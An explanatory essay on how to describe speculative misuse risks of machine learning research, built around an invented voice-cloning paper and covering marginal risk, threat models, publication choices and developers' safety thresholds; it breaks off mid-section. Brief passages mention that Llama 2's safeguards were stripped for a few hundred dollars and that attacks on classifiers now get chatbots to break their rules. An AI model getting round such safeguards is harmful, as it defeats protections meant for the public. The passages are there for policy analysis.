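# How to frame speculative misuse risks of machine learning research

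## What a speculative misuse risk is and what it means to frame one

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve at a task by learning from data. Researchers in the field publish most of what they find, often with the code and sometimes with the trained model, and other people build on it. Occasionally a researcher sees how a criminal could use a finished result. The risk is speculative when the worry rests on an argument about what people might do, usually because the tool is new and nobody outside the lab has used it, so there is no evidence that any criminal will. Framing the risk means deciding how to describe it in the paper, and a journalist may later have to decide how to describe it in a headline. People who agree on nearly all the facts of a case can disagree sharply about how to do this.

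### An invented paper

Real cases come with reputations attached, so an invented one is easier to think with. Suppose a research group publishes a system that clones a person's voice from 5 seconds of recorded speech, where earlier systems needed 30. The group measured how closely the copies match the originals. It did not study fraud, and at the time of publication nobody has committed any with the system. (Neither the group nor the paper exists.)

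Voice-cloning scams already happen, though. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on the most capable AI systems, describes scammers who use cloned voices to pose as executives or family members, and executives who approved transfers of millions to fraudsters. It cites an experiment in which listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody really knows how common these scams are, because most of the evidence comes from databases of individual incidents and victims are often too embarrassed to report what happened.

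### The terms

The *misuse risk* of a research result, model or tool is the chance that someone deliberately uses it to cause harm. A fraudster who uses a voice-cloning model to phone a father in his daughter's voice and ask for money is misusing the model. If a hospital's synthetic announcer garbles a ward number, that is an accident rather than misuse. This definition doesn't include how bad the harm would be, whereas Bengio and colleagues define risk as probability and severity combined. It helps to keep the two separate, because people may mistake a description of a small chance of something terrible for a claim that it is likely.

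*Dual use* is a much weaker idea, meaning only that something can be used for both good and harm. The cloner could preserve the voice of someone who is losing it to illness, or impersonate that same person to their bank. Nearly everything useful in machine learning is dual use in this sense, so the label alone is a poor guide to how worried to be.

A *speculative risk* rests mainly on argument or extrapolation, because nobody has observed or measured the harm. Voice-clone fraud already has victims, but the claim that a paper on a new voice-cloning system will lead to more of it is speculative. A writer who cites the known victims as evidence about the new system confuses the two. A speculative risk can still be real, and even large. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive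 data may leave people exposed.

A technology's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) builds a method of assessment around this idea. One of its examples is a language model that gives out biological information anyone could read on Wikipedia, so it duplicates an existing risk. The paper's cloner would newly expose people with at least 5 but fewer than 30 seconds of speech that a stranger could obtain. There may be a great many of them, or hardly any whom a fraudster would bother with. Their number matters only if a shortage of audio was holding fraudsters back.

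Judging the marginal risk of research requires a *threat model*, a description of who would cause the harm, by what steps, with what resources and against whom. For example, a lone fraudster with a laptop and no training in machine learning might copy a short voicemail greeting, clone the voice, phone the speaker's grandmother and ask for bail money. If the attacker is instead an intelligence service, the marginal risk is close to zero, because the service could probably already get 30 seconds of almost anyone's speech.

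Even careful analyses tend to complete only part of this exercise. Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier analyses of misuse, including a 2019 paper by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone that dealt with voice-cloning scams. The paper scored well for identifying the threat and stating its assumptions. It had much less on how much damage such scams were already doing, how well existing defences worked, and how an openly released cloner compared with closed ones or with other tools. An analysis with gaps like these cannot show an increase in risk on its own, though Kapoor and colleagues add that the gaps don't make it wrong.

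A *path-dependent harm* is one whose likelihood depends on the order of events and on steps that are hard to undo. The general idea comes from the social sciences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) illustrates it with British railways, where an Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of track. Early choices of that kind become difficult to reverse. In machine learning, the hard-to-undo step is often the release of a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, because the developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation. Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers under a licence in 2023, and the weights leaked almost at once. For the cloner, suppose some banks still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity. Releasing the weights before those banks change their checks would do more damage than releasing them afterwards, because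 thieves would have a head start.

*Framing* a risk means choosing what to stress, compare and leave out when describing it, and how certain to sound. "Clones fooled listeners 80% of the time" and "listeners saw through one clone in five" report the same result but leave readers with different impressions. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people make different decisions depending on whether equivalent facts are presented as gains or losses. No wording is neutral, because a writer has to begin with something and compare it with something.

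### Two ways to get it wrong

Here is an alarmist sentence about the invented paper:

> Criminals now need just five seconds of audio to steal the voice of anyone you love.

And a dismissive one:

> Voice cloning has been around for years, and this system only does it with less audio.

Each contains a fact. The first leaves out that criminals needed 30 seconds before, so a reader will assume they previously could do nothing. It also leaves out the rest of the crime. The fraudster has to find a victim, get a phone number, tell a convincing story and collect the money untraced, and the new system helps with none of that. The word "now" also presents an untested possibility as a current fact.

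The dismissive sentence gives the baseline, but the word "only" implies that the drop from 30 seconds to 5 makes no practical difference, which nobody has checked. A voicemail greeting might last 5 seconds but seldom lasts 30, so the change could expose people who were previously out of reach. The sentence also omits the scams already on record and doesn't say whether the group has put the weights online, which could not be undone.

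*Alarmist framing* is wording more forceful than its evidence warrants. People usually disagree about whether a given warning is alarmist. Someone could defend the first sentence by arguing that families ought to agree on a password this week, and that a paragraph of qualifications will not get them to do it.

### Three separate choices

Arguments about misuse often go wrong because people are answering different questions. Whether to do the research, whether to publish it, and how to describe its risks are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

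Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest assessing risk at the start of a project, when a group can still drop a direction or watch it more closely. Biomedical researchers do something similar when they submit proposals to review boards. Early assessment is harder in machine learning because much of the work produces general abilities that people then put to many different uses. The voice-cloning group, for example, may have set out to improve audiobooks.

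Whittlestone and Ovadya split the decision to publish into what a group releases, when, and to whom. The voice-cloning group could publish the paper but withhold the weights, publish everything after a six-month delay, or give the working system only to people who build detectors of fake audio. Labs often make such choices for commercial or practical reasons, and few routinely release everything another team would need to run the system.

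How a research group describes a risk is a separate choice from what it releases. The group could release everything with a grim warning, or withhold the model weights and hardly mention why. In practice the two choices affect each other, because outsiders read a decision to withhold as a claim about danger, as they did in 2019 when OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2. But a person can think the group was right to publish and wrong in how it described the result, so an argument that treats these as one question won't settle either.

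### How the question reached the field

People working on computer security and dangerous pathogens had argued about publication for years before machine learning researchers took up the question seriously. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is a good marker of that change. It grew out of a workshop on "bad actor" risks at Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, OpenAI and elsewhere. It covers only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

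Machine learning researchers at the time shared their work by default, and when they held something back it was mostly to protect a commercial or scientific lead. Brundage and colleagues asked them to reconsider this practice. They suggested that researchers might delay some findings or not publish them at all, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the maker has had time to fix it. They also suggested that a group might assess the risk of a result before deciding how much of it to release. As an example of something possibly too risky to publish in full, they gave voice synthesis for a chosen speaker, which a company called Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer as a service. They proposed no fixed rule, and they repeated several times that openness has benefits.

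They also saw that a company could claim to be protecting the public when it really wanted to keep a result from its competitors, so they asked anyone who adopted new restrictions to state the reasons publicly, where other people could evaluate them. This request matters for framing because it makes the explanation part of the decision. They also asked whether anyone could find a short account of AI somewhere between the "robot apocalypse" and the "automation boon". Their tentative suggestion was "dual-use", which is accurate but does little to help a reader judge how worried to be about a particular paper.

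### How far informed people differ

More evidence since 2018 has not produced agreement about which dangers come first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used a three-round Delphi process, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's, and can then revise their own. The experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common picks were weapons and cyberattacks (in 26.8% of the top threes), power centralization (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%).

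Nearly three quarters of the panel did not pick even the risk chosen most often. If the picks had been spread evenly over all 24 risks, 12.5% of the panel would have picked each one, and about twice that share picked the top one. Saeri and colleagues call the pattern "dispersion rather than consensus", which seems fair.

For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%, assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were. These figures are averages of belief, not measured frequencies, and the experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. The estimates also depend heavily on the definition of "catastrophic", which on the study's scale covered more than $100 billion in financial losses as well as more than a million deaths. A reader who sees "a 10% chance of catastrophe" in a headline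 will probably picture the deaths. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions (800 million deaths, in one case) produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

Informed people disagree widely about misuse risks. Whittlestone and Ovadya, writing about publication in particular, trace much of the disagreement to a few underlying beliefs. People differ on how likely misuse is, how bad it would be if less openness left a few rich labs in control, and whether withholding a result achieves anything when another group may release the same thing anyway. Some also expect far more dangerous systems soon, which makes it worth practising caution on today's.

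Most of the argument about what to say comes from four positions, and many people hold more than one. Those who would *warn early* think a researcher who sees a plausible route to serious harm should speak up without waiting for evidence, because it may arrive too late to prevent the harm. Others want authors to *claim only what the evidence shows* and to state the baseline and the uncertainty alongside the worry. Some *distrust alarm as publicity* because they think describing the technology as dangerously powerful advertises it and draws attention away from the people it is already hurting. Those who would *control the details* care less about a warning's tone than about what it reveals, so they would describe the danger in general terms and withhold anything that could help someone cause the harm.

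## The case for warning early on thin evidence

People who want researchers to warn early think a particular misuse is likely enough, given how bad it could be, that somebody should start preparing before the evidence comes in. They seldom claim that it is likely to happen. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, is among the best-known people with this view. He writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that, given the stakes, people should want "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about".

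Bengio writes mostly about catastrophes and AI systems more capable than people. A speculative misuse risk may be much smaller, such as a new way to steal from bank customers. His reasoning applies to ordinary research only where the harm would be large or hard to undo.

### A small chance of a large harm

The simplest argument for warning early is based on expected value. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 units of something people value is an average loss of 100 units, the same as a certain loss of 100. Anyone who would act on the certain loss but ignore the 1% chance should explain why.

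Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), advises working out the details of plausible but uncertain scenarios before dismissing them, whereas a common view is that scenarios nobody can model properly should count for very little. He accepts that uncertainty should lower a risk's weight, but he distinguishes "uncertain" from "unlikely". Extra fraud from the invented voice cloner would be unlikely if someone had interviewed convicted fraudsters and learned that they never run short of audio. Nobody has done that, so it is merely uncertain. The group could give a modest warning, saying that it doesn't know whether shorter recordings would help fraudsters and that someone who studies fraud should find out.

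Critics compare multiplying probability by harm to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that he exists. By the same logic, anyone could demand action by describing a big enough disaster. Bengio replies that the chances aren't tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that the losses needn't be infinite to justify attention. This is a fair answer for AI as a whole, but somebody warning about one voice-cloning paper can't use the 5% figure and needs an estimate for that paper, which usually doesn't exist.

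### Who has to prove what

When evidence is thin, decisions depend heavily on who has to produce it. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, his testimony to a US Senate forum, Bengio (2023) proposed that a potentially dangerous system "should be considered unsafe until proven safe". He compared such a system to a new drug, whose maker has to demonstrate safety before selling it.

When nobody has evidence either way, a developer may release a system if critics must show harm, but not if the developer must show safety. New technology nearly always starts with little evidence, so the choice of rule will settle many cases before anyone runs a test. Bengio also has a practical reason for wanting companies to prove safety, since they would then have to pay for safety research. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that when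 testers find no dangerous abilities in a model, others treat it as safe, though the testers may have missed something.

Bengio's proposal covers only systems capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous. He asks developers to show that these are "sufficiently safe" and concedes that a perfect guarantee may never be possible. A rule that required proof against all misuse would ban almost everything, because nobody can prove that no stranger will ever misuse a text generator. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, suggests that a safety claim needs stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the failure would be. Commercial aviation works roughly like this, with a design target for catastrophic failure of below one in a billion per flight hour. Navaie uses this figure only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable record of failures to calculate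 from.

The 5-second voice cloner falls far below Bengio's threshold. For such work, his argument supports the weaker claim that authors shouldn't cite the absence of known misuse as evidence of safety when nobody has looked for any.

### Steps that nobody can take back

Engineers usually learn by releasing something, watching it fail and fixing it. Bengio accepts that this often serves society well, but it requires that people can still fix the thing after it fails. The owner of a closed AI system can fix a newly discovered weakness for every user at once, whereas nobody can fix the copies of an openly released model on other people's computers. Built-in safeguards don't solve this, since other people can remove them. Bengio told the Senate forum that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 took little effort and a few hundred dollars.

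Releasing too soon is therefore a worse mistake than waiting too long, because a release can't be undone. A research group that waits six months for no good reason can still publish in month seven. Delay can also do permanent damage, though, which narrows the difference somewhat. A patient who loses the ability to speak in month three, before recording enough audio for the older system, can't record it later.

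Path dependence usually builds up a step at a time. With the voice cloner, it might go like this:

1. The method is new. The research group could still withhold the model, and a bank that was thinking of using voice checks could choose something else at little cost. Nobody knows yet whether any of this matters.
2. The group posts the weights. Hobbyists build easy-to-use programs around them, and other labs improve on the method.
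3. Banks that haven't heard of the problem enrol more customers in voice checks. They sign contracts, train staff and write procedures. Jedlička traces this kind of lock-in mainly to sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others, and less to one option being technically better.
4. The first thefts occur. Now there is evidence, but nobody can withdraw the weights, and replacing the voice checks takes far longer than avoiding them would have.

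By the time there is good evidence of a risk, the easy ways to address it are gone. This is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who observed that a technology is easy to change while it is young, when people can't yet foresee its effects, and hard to change once those effects are plain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies this lesson to lawmaking, and it counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm.

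### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show the value of starting early. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, two years from now, criminals will have a practical way to beat banks' voice checks with short recordings. Replacing the checks takes three years. Customers would lose 100 units for each year that criminals have the method and banks have not yet replaced the checks.

If the banks start today, they finish in year 3. If the method arrives in year 2, customers are then exposed for one year and lose 100 units. If the banks instead wait for the first theft, they start in year 2 and finish in year 5, so customers are exposed for three years and lose 300 units. Starting early therefore saves 200 units if the method arrives and nothing if it doesn't. Since the probability that it arrives is 0.05, starting early saves 0.05 × 200 = 10 units on average.

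| | 5% chance of misuse | 0.5% chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss if banks start now | 5 units | 0.5 units |
| Average loss if banks start at first use | 15 units | 1.5 units |
| Average saving from starting now | 10 units | 1 unit |

An early warning that prompts the banks to prepare is worth having only if the extra cost of preparing now is less than the expected saving. Only the extra cost counts, because banks that wait may have to pay for the replacement anyway. If preparing now costs an extra 4 units and saves 200 if the threat is real, it breaks even at a probability of 4 ÷ 200, or 2%, so it is a good bet at 5% and a bad one at 0.5%.

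The case for warning before there is good evidence depends on timing as much as probability. The defence has to take longer to build than the threat takes to arrive. If the banks could replace their checks in three months, starting now would prevent only that much exposure and save 1.25 units at the 5% chance. If the method couldn't arrive before year 5, the banks could wait two years for better evidence and still finish in time. The example also assumes that losses stop once the defence is in place. If the harm is irreversible, as with deaths, more of the benefit comes from being ready beforehand, and even the one year of exposure may be unacceptable.

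### Practising while the stakes are low

Institutions can take longer to build than technical defences. Laws, regulators and treaties need "many years, if not decades", according to Bengio, and nobody knows when the most capable systems will arrive. Scientific habits also change slowly. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues proposed assessing the risks of research before publication. In March 2019, Claire Leibowicz, Steven Adler and Peter Eckersley were still asking whether such reviews could work at all, at a dinner they co-hosted with OpenAI. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* describes the dinner, which was prompted by OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. The company had defended that decision partly as practice for stronger models.

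The argument for practising on weak models is that nobody gets a review system right the first time. Reviewers have to learn what a dangerous result looks like, rival labs have to agree on what to withhold, and authors need a way to appeal decisions they think are wrong. If reviewers wrongly hold back a weak model for a few months, they do little harm and learn something. Wrongly withholding or releasing a model that really can do damage could have very serious consequences.

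Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has spent much of his career attacking machine learning systems, represented Google at a 2019 OpenAI dinner about GPT-2, intending to argue that the caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) still thinks the worries about GPT-2 itself were unfounded. But he says he was "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was not capable enough to hurt anyone, and the people who worried about its successors had a point he had missed.

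This story supports the argument for practising, since a harmless model is ideal for it. But the exercise didn't persuade a well-informed sceptic at the time, and caution over a harmless model may even make people less willing to listen in future.

Carlini later took up the case for early preparation himself. In a talk to language-model researchers that became an essay, Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, answers the suggestion that a problem 20 years away can wait: "in 20 years, it will be 20 years from now". He had by then moved about half of his working time to risks he would once have called science fiction. (He works at Anthropic, which sells language models, and he tells readers to bear that in mind.)

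### Choosing which danger to warn about

Carlini wants researchers to warn early, but he thinks many of them start with the wrong danger. Talk of AI wiping out humanity sounds like science fiction, and he reports that "entirely reasonable researchers" who hear it then dismiss nearer risks that don't sound like science fiction. He bases this on his own conversations and didn't measure the effect.

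Carlini's example of a nearer risk is phishing, in which criminals trick people by email into handing over money or passwords. Researching a victim well enough to write a convincing email takes a person hours or days and might cost hundreds of dollars, so criminals save it for valuable targets. A language model could do the research in minutes or hours for a tiny fraction of the cost, and Carlini points out that models had become about 100 times cheaper in three years. He is still extrapolating, but from an existing crime and a price that people can check. Readers can disagree with him about when such attacks will become common without accepting any claims about machines taking over.

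He has two reasons for starting with risks like this. Any system capable of killing everyone could do lesser damage first, so the lesser harms are more likely and would come earlier. And once governments have rules for the nearer harms, they can extend them to the larger ones. He says the plan would fail if AI went from generally capable to far beyond human ability in days or weeks, because nobody would have time to extend the rules. It would also fail if the nearer harms arrived and people just got used to them.

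Carlini doesn't want people who fear the larger risks to keep quiet, though. He compares them and those worried about more immediate harms to protesters outside a coal plant. Some live nearby and object to the soot, others have travelled far to object to climate change, and both want the plant to stop burning coal. The practical advice for a researcher describing a possible misuse is to begin with a harm the audience already recognises and to say which further steps are guesswork.

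### Objections and replies

**The probability is a guess.** In the bank example, moving from 5% to 0.5% reversed the answer, and few people could say confidently which figure is closer. Bengio tries to make such guesses easier to examine by splitting them up. His poll asks experts for the chance that people will know how to build an affordable superhuman AI within ten years, the chance that someone will then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal, and the chance that existing defences will hold. Multiplying the first two by the chance that the defences fail gives the risk of deliberate catastrophe. A further question covers accidents.

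Suppose one respondent answers 50% to all three questions, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Another answers 20% and 10%, and gives the defences a 90% chance of holding, and so a 10% chance of failing, which gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. Neither set of answers is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of more than 60. Splitting the question lets the respondents see where they disagree, but not who is right.

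Bengio trusts averages of expert guesses about as much as economists' long-term forecasts. He says they are informative but not enough on their own to determine policy. That seems about right, and it is a reason not to put a single confident figure in a warning. In the bank example, an author could instead give the break-even figure, saying that preparing makes sense if the chance is above 2%, and let readers judge whether it is.

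**Early rules can lock in too.** A rule that people write before they understand a problem can gather its own staff, contracts and defenders. This risk is one half of the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. Jack Clark, who helped write the 2018 report on malicious uses while at OpenAI, came to share this worry. "Policy is a ratchet and things tend to accrete over time", he said in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in June 2024. Clark urged extreme caution about giving governments new powers, though he still wanted them to monitor AI's abilities and effects.

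The usual reply is to choose early measures that don't depend on knowing exactly what is coming. Bengio lists monitoring, tests of what models can do, reporting requirements and audits, and notes that controls on biological agents don't depend on knowing which pathogen someone might use. Carlini writes if-then statements in advance. For instance, he might support releasing models openly as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. A sceptic can agree to that without giving anything up, because they expect that models will never be able to do this.

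If-then statements are a good answer to premature rules, but their conditions need care when a step is irreversible. If the voice-cloning group promised to stop distributing its model after the first confirmed theft, stopping then would do almost no good. A better condition is one the group can check before release, such as whether independent testers can get past a bank's voice check with 5 seconds of audio.

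**The warning may not speed up the defence.** The average saving of 10 units in the bank example depends on the banks starting work when they are warned. If there is only a 30% chance that they do, the saving falls to 3 units. A warning could also give criminals the idea. If that tripled the chance of misuse to 15%, the average loss would be 15 units even if the banks started at once, the same as with no warning.

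Carlini's own field is a discouraging precedent. Researchers there spent years publishing ways to fool image classifiers, such as changing a photo of a cat imperceptibly so that the program labels it guacamole. Carlini now says this particular attack was never much of a practical worry, though he doesn't regret the work. The general weakness was real, and people now exploit it to get chatbots to break their rules. In March 2025, after a decade of published attacks, Carlini wrote that researchers hadn't made "nearly enough progress" on defending against them.

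He found little sign of a wider shift in effort either. By his quick count, about 80% of the papers at the 2025 language-modelling conference where he spoke were on making models better and 10% to 20% were related to safety, much the same as the year before. The count can't show how few safety papers there would have been without the warnings.

People who favor early warnings reply that a partial effect is still worth having. Bengio says that even lowering the probability of a catastrophe would be a win, and that nobody needs to wait for a perfect remedy. That is true if the warning takes little effort, and a paragraph in a paper takes very little. But this reply leaves open who will act on the paragraph. The voice-cloning group would probably do more good by telling banks that use voice checks which recordings get through than by telling the public to fear phone calls.

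## The case for claiming no more than the evidence shows

If the voice-cloning group did call a bank, somebody there would ask whether a clone had passed a voice check, how often, and whether an older system with a longer recording would have done just as well. People who want authors to claim only what the evidence shows accept warnings, but they object to sentences that imply a test nobody ran. They advise authors to work out what kind of evidence exists and compare it with what people could already do before choosing a verb for the claim.

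### From "could" to "does"

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to judge how likely people are to misuse an AI system for a particular harm, in three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Somebody has to think of the harm first. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that breaks into air traffic radio with a synthetic voice. Nobody will test whether this would fool pilots until someone has thought of it.

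At the plausibility stage, testers try to find out whether the system can do the harmful thing even once, mostly by red-teaming, or playing the attacker. They don't have to complete the harm, because success at a similar task can be enough. For example, a system that designs new harmless chemicals could plausibly design poisonous ones. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest a safety margin, counting a model as capable if it falls just short but would probably succeed with a little more training.

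Tests of whether a model can do something dangerous are fairly quick, and a lab can run them before release, but a failure is hard to interpret. Developers discover many of a model's abilities by trial and error, and researchers once improved a model's performance by putting "Take a deep breath" in front of the request. A model may therefore fail only because the tester didn't find the right prompt. A failure is more reassuring if testers have deliberately trained the model to do the dangerous task and it still fails, but if it succeeds, they have a dangerous model to keep secure.

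A system that has done a task once is not necessarily a useful tool for it, so at the performance stage researchers measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply it works, using standard tests, experiments and cost estimates. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators replied to the model's letters only a few percent less often, so someone faking public opinion would lose little by automating the letters. But researchers can't ethically test a new model by giving it to a propaganda agency, and results from volunteers in a lab may not apply to criminals.

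Observed use is direct evidence of who misuses a system, for what and how often. It comes from company logs, journalists and incident databases. Actual misuse can differ from what people predicted. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. However, observed cases are a biased sample because competent criminals try to avoid detection, and collecting more cases of the same sort can make the bias worse.

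Goldstein and Sastry wrote for people who assess risks and don't prescribe any wording. Still, each kind of evidence supports a different sentence. Here are some invented findings about the voice cloner:

| Stage | What somebody found | What the group could write |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | One clone passed one bank's voice check | "A clone made from 5 seconds of speech can pass a bank's voice check." |
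| Performance | 5-second clones passed in 12 of 40 attempts, and an older system's 30-second clones in 14 of 40 | "In our test, 5 seconds of speech worked about as well as 30 did before." |
| Observed use | Police traced three thefts to the system | "Criminals have used this system in at least three thefts." |

The group as first described had none of this evidence, so it could say only that the clones closely matched the originals and that it hadn't tried them on a bank. To claim that "Criminals now need just five seconds", it would need evidence from the bottom row.

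### What the new system adds

Goldstein and Sastry treat comparison with other tools as one part of the performance stage. The marginal-risk method of Kapoor and colleagues gives it far more room, in six steps. They wrote about open foundation models, which are large general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. One of their own examples is sexual images of real people, made without consent:

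1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would do what, and with which resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, making images of public figures or people they know.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People already did this with Photoshop and simpler face-swapping tools. Users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across sites. Little stops people from getting the software.
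4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can adapt an open model to one particular person, after which someone with no expertise can produce the images. There are already victims.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can recall them. Websites could still refuse to host versions that someone has tailored to this purpose.
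6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Kapoor and colleagues assume that people will keep misusing the models already in circulation, even if later ones have better safeguards.

Assessing how much risk open models add can support a strong warning or a mild one. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk of people making intimate images of others without consent. Using the same steps, they found little added risk from software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers had owned such tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and in early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open model.

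Most of the seven misuse studies they graded stopped well before the final step. Those on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons got no credit for step 4. The phishing study didn't analyse whether emails written by a language model would get past email services' filters. The disinformation study worked out what a propagandist would save on writing, but not what it costs to run fake accounts and avoid moderators, which is probably the larger expense. Only the study on child sexual abuse material completed every step.

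In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result reached policymakers and the press, even though the exercise had no comparison group using a search engine. A summary of the Kapoor paper from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, calls it "a cautionary tale". The students had shown that the risk was plausible, but readers thought they had shown more than that.

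Even step 1 is done less often than one might expect. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could lead to catastrophe. Writing the steps down at least gives critics something definite to disagree with. For example, two people arguing about phishing may find that one means the quality of the emails and the other means the quality of the spam filter.

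Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't determine whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the benefits against the risk, and that it can't cover a danger nobody has thought of.

### Compared with what?

Any claim about added risk needs a baseline, and the largest developers don't agree on one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the published thresholds at which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI say a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards.

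For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would enable compared with a world "without generative AI". OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, with no stated comparison. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds in February 2026. That April, OpenAI added safeguards after GPT-5.5 crossed the company's threshold, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, even though it did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack.

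For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI does give a baseline, and an unusually precise one. Its threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps that date. Anthropic's lower threshold, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, is that a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, with no year or tool for comparison. Anthropic has itself said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes. (It has since reworded its higher threshold, for novel weapons.)

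Whether a model seems to add much risk depends on which year's tools it is compared with. Suppose novices using 2021 tools succeed at some dangerous planning task 10% of the time, each new generation of models adds 4 percentage points, and a developer promises to act on an increase of 10 points. Compared with 2021, the third generation passes that threshold, with an increase of 12 points. If each generation is compared only with the one before it, none ever passes, even though the success rate has tripled to 30% by the fifth. With a fixed 2021 baseline, however, a new model can count as dangerous even when it is no better than one already free to download, and withholding it would protect nobody. An author who writes "this adds little risk" should therefore say whether that means little since last year or little since chatbots became common.

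A claim can have a precise baseline and still be vague elsewhere. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether the model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them.

### Why worry collects on risks that nobody can analyse

Even if everyone followed this advice and studied every risk they could, the remaining worries would be a skewed sample. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, argues that when a danger first sounds serious, closer study will usually make it look smaller. Worry then fades for the risks that people can study and persists for the ones they can't.

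Garfinkel wrote about threats to human survival, but the reasoning is general. Take ten proposed dangers, each of which seems on first hearing to have a 10% chance of being a major risk. Researchers can analyse six of them and can't analyse the other four. The example needs some assumptions:

- Each danger either is a major risk or isn't.
- The first impressions are well judged, so about one in ten such dangers is real.
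- Analysis, where it is possible, gives the right answer with certainty.
- Real dangers are no harder to analyse than false ones.
- The ten are independent of each other.

Each of the six dangers that can be studied has a 10% chance of being real, so the chance that all six are false alarms is 0.9^6, or about 53%. In that case, their probabilities fall to 0% and the other four stay at 10%. The list of worries then contains only dangers that nobody could study, although nobody has learned anything new about them. In the other 47% of cases, at least one of the six proves real and moves to the top of the list with a probability of 100%.

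The 10% already allows for the nine in ten scares that come to nothing, so it would be a mistake to mark down the four leftover worries for that reason or to call them an illusion. Garfinkel thinks it is perfectly rational to go on worrying more about the unstudied four, while expecting to look over-worried later. In the 1960s and 70s, many serious people feared that overpopulation would soon bring disaster. It didn't, but Garfinkel thinks someone who had just heard the argument might reasonably have given it a 10% chance.

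Readers of the post questioned its assumptions. One thought 10% was far too high a first estimate for a danger that merely sounds plausible. If the estimate later falls to 1% for 99 in 100 such dangers and rises to 100% for the other, the first estimate should be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%. Garfinkel replied that the 10% applied only to the most plausible few, and that something like the collapse of honeybee populations should start below 1%. Another reader noticed, and Garfinkel agreed, that the argument needs a short list of dangers. With 60 analysable dangers instead of six, the chance that every one is a false alarm drops to about 0.2%, so people would almost certainly have a real and well-understood danger to worry about instead.

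The exchange about 2% and 10% is the more troubling one for anyone writing a warning. When a danger is hard to analyze, the final estimate is mostly the first impression, and people's first impressions differ widely. Two warnings might both give a figure of 10%, even if one followed a year of testing and the other an afternoon's thought. A measured author would tell readers how they arrived at the figure.

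### When evidence comes late or goes stale

The bank example raises an objection to this approach. By the time anyone observes criminals using the system, its weights may already be public and the banks may have committed to voice checks. An author who waits for observed use may therefore give a warning too late to influence either decision.

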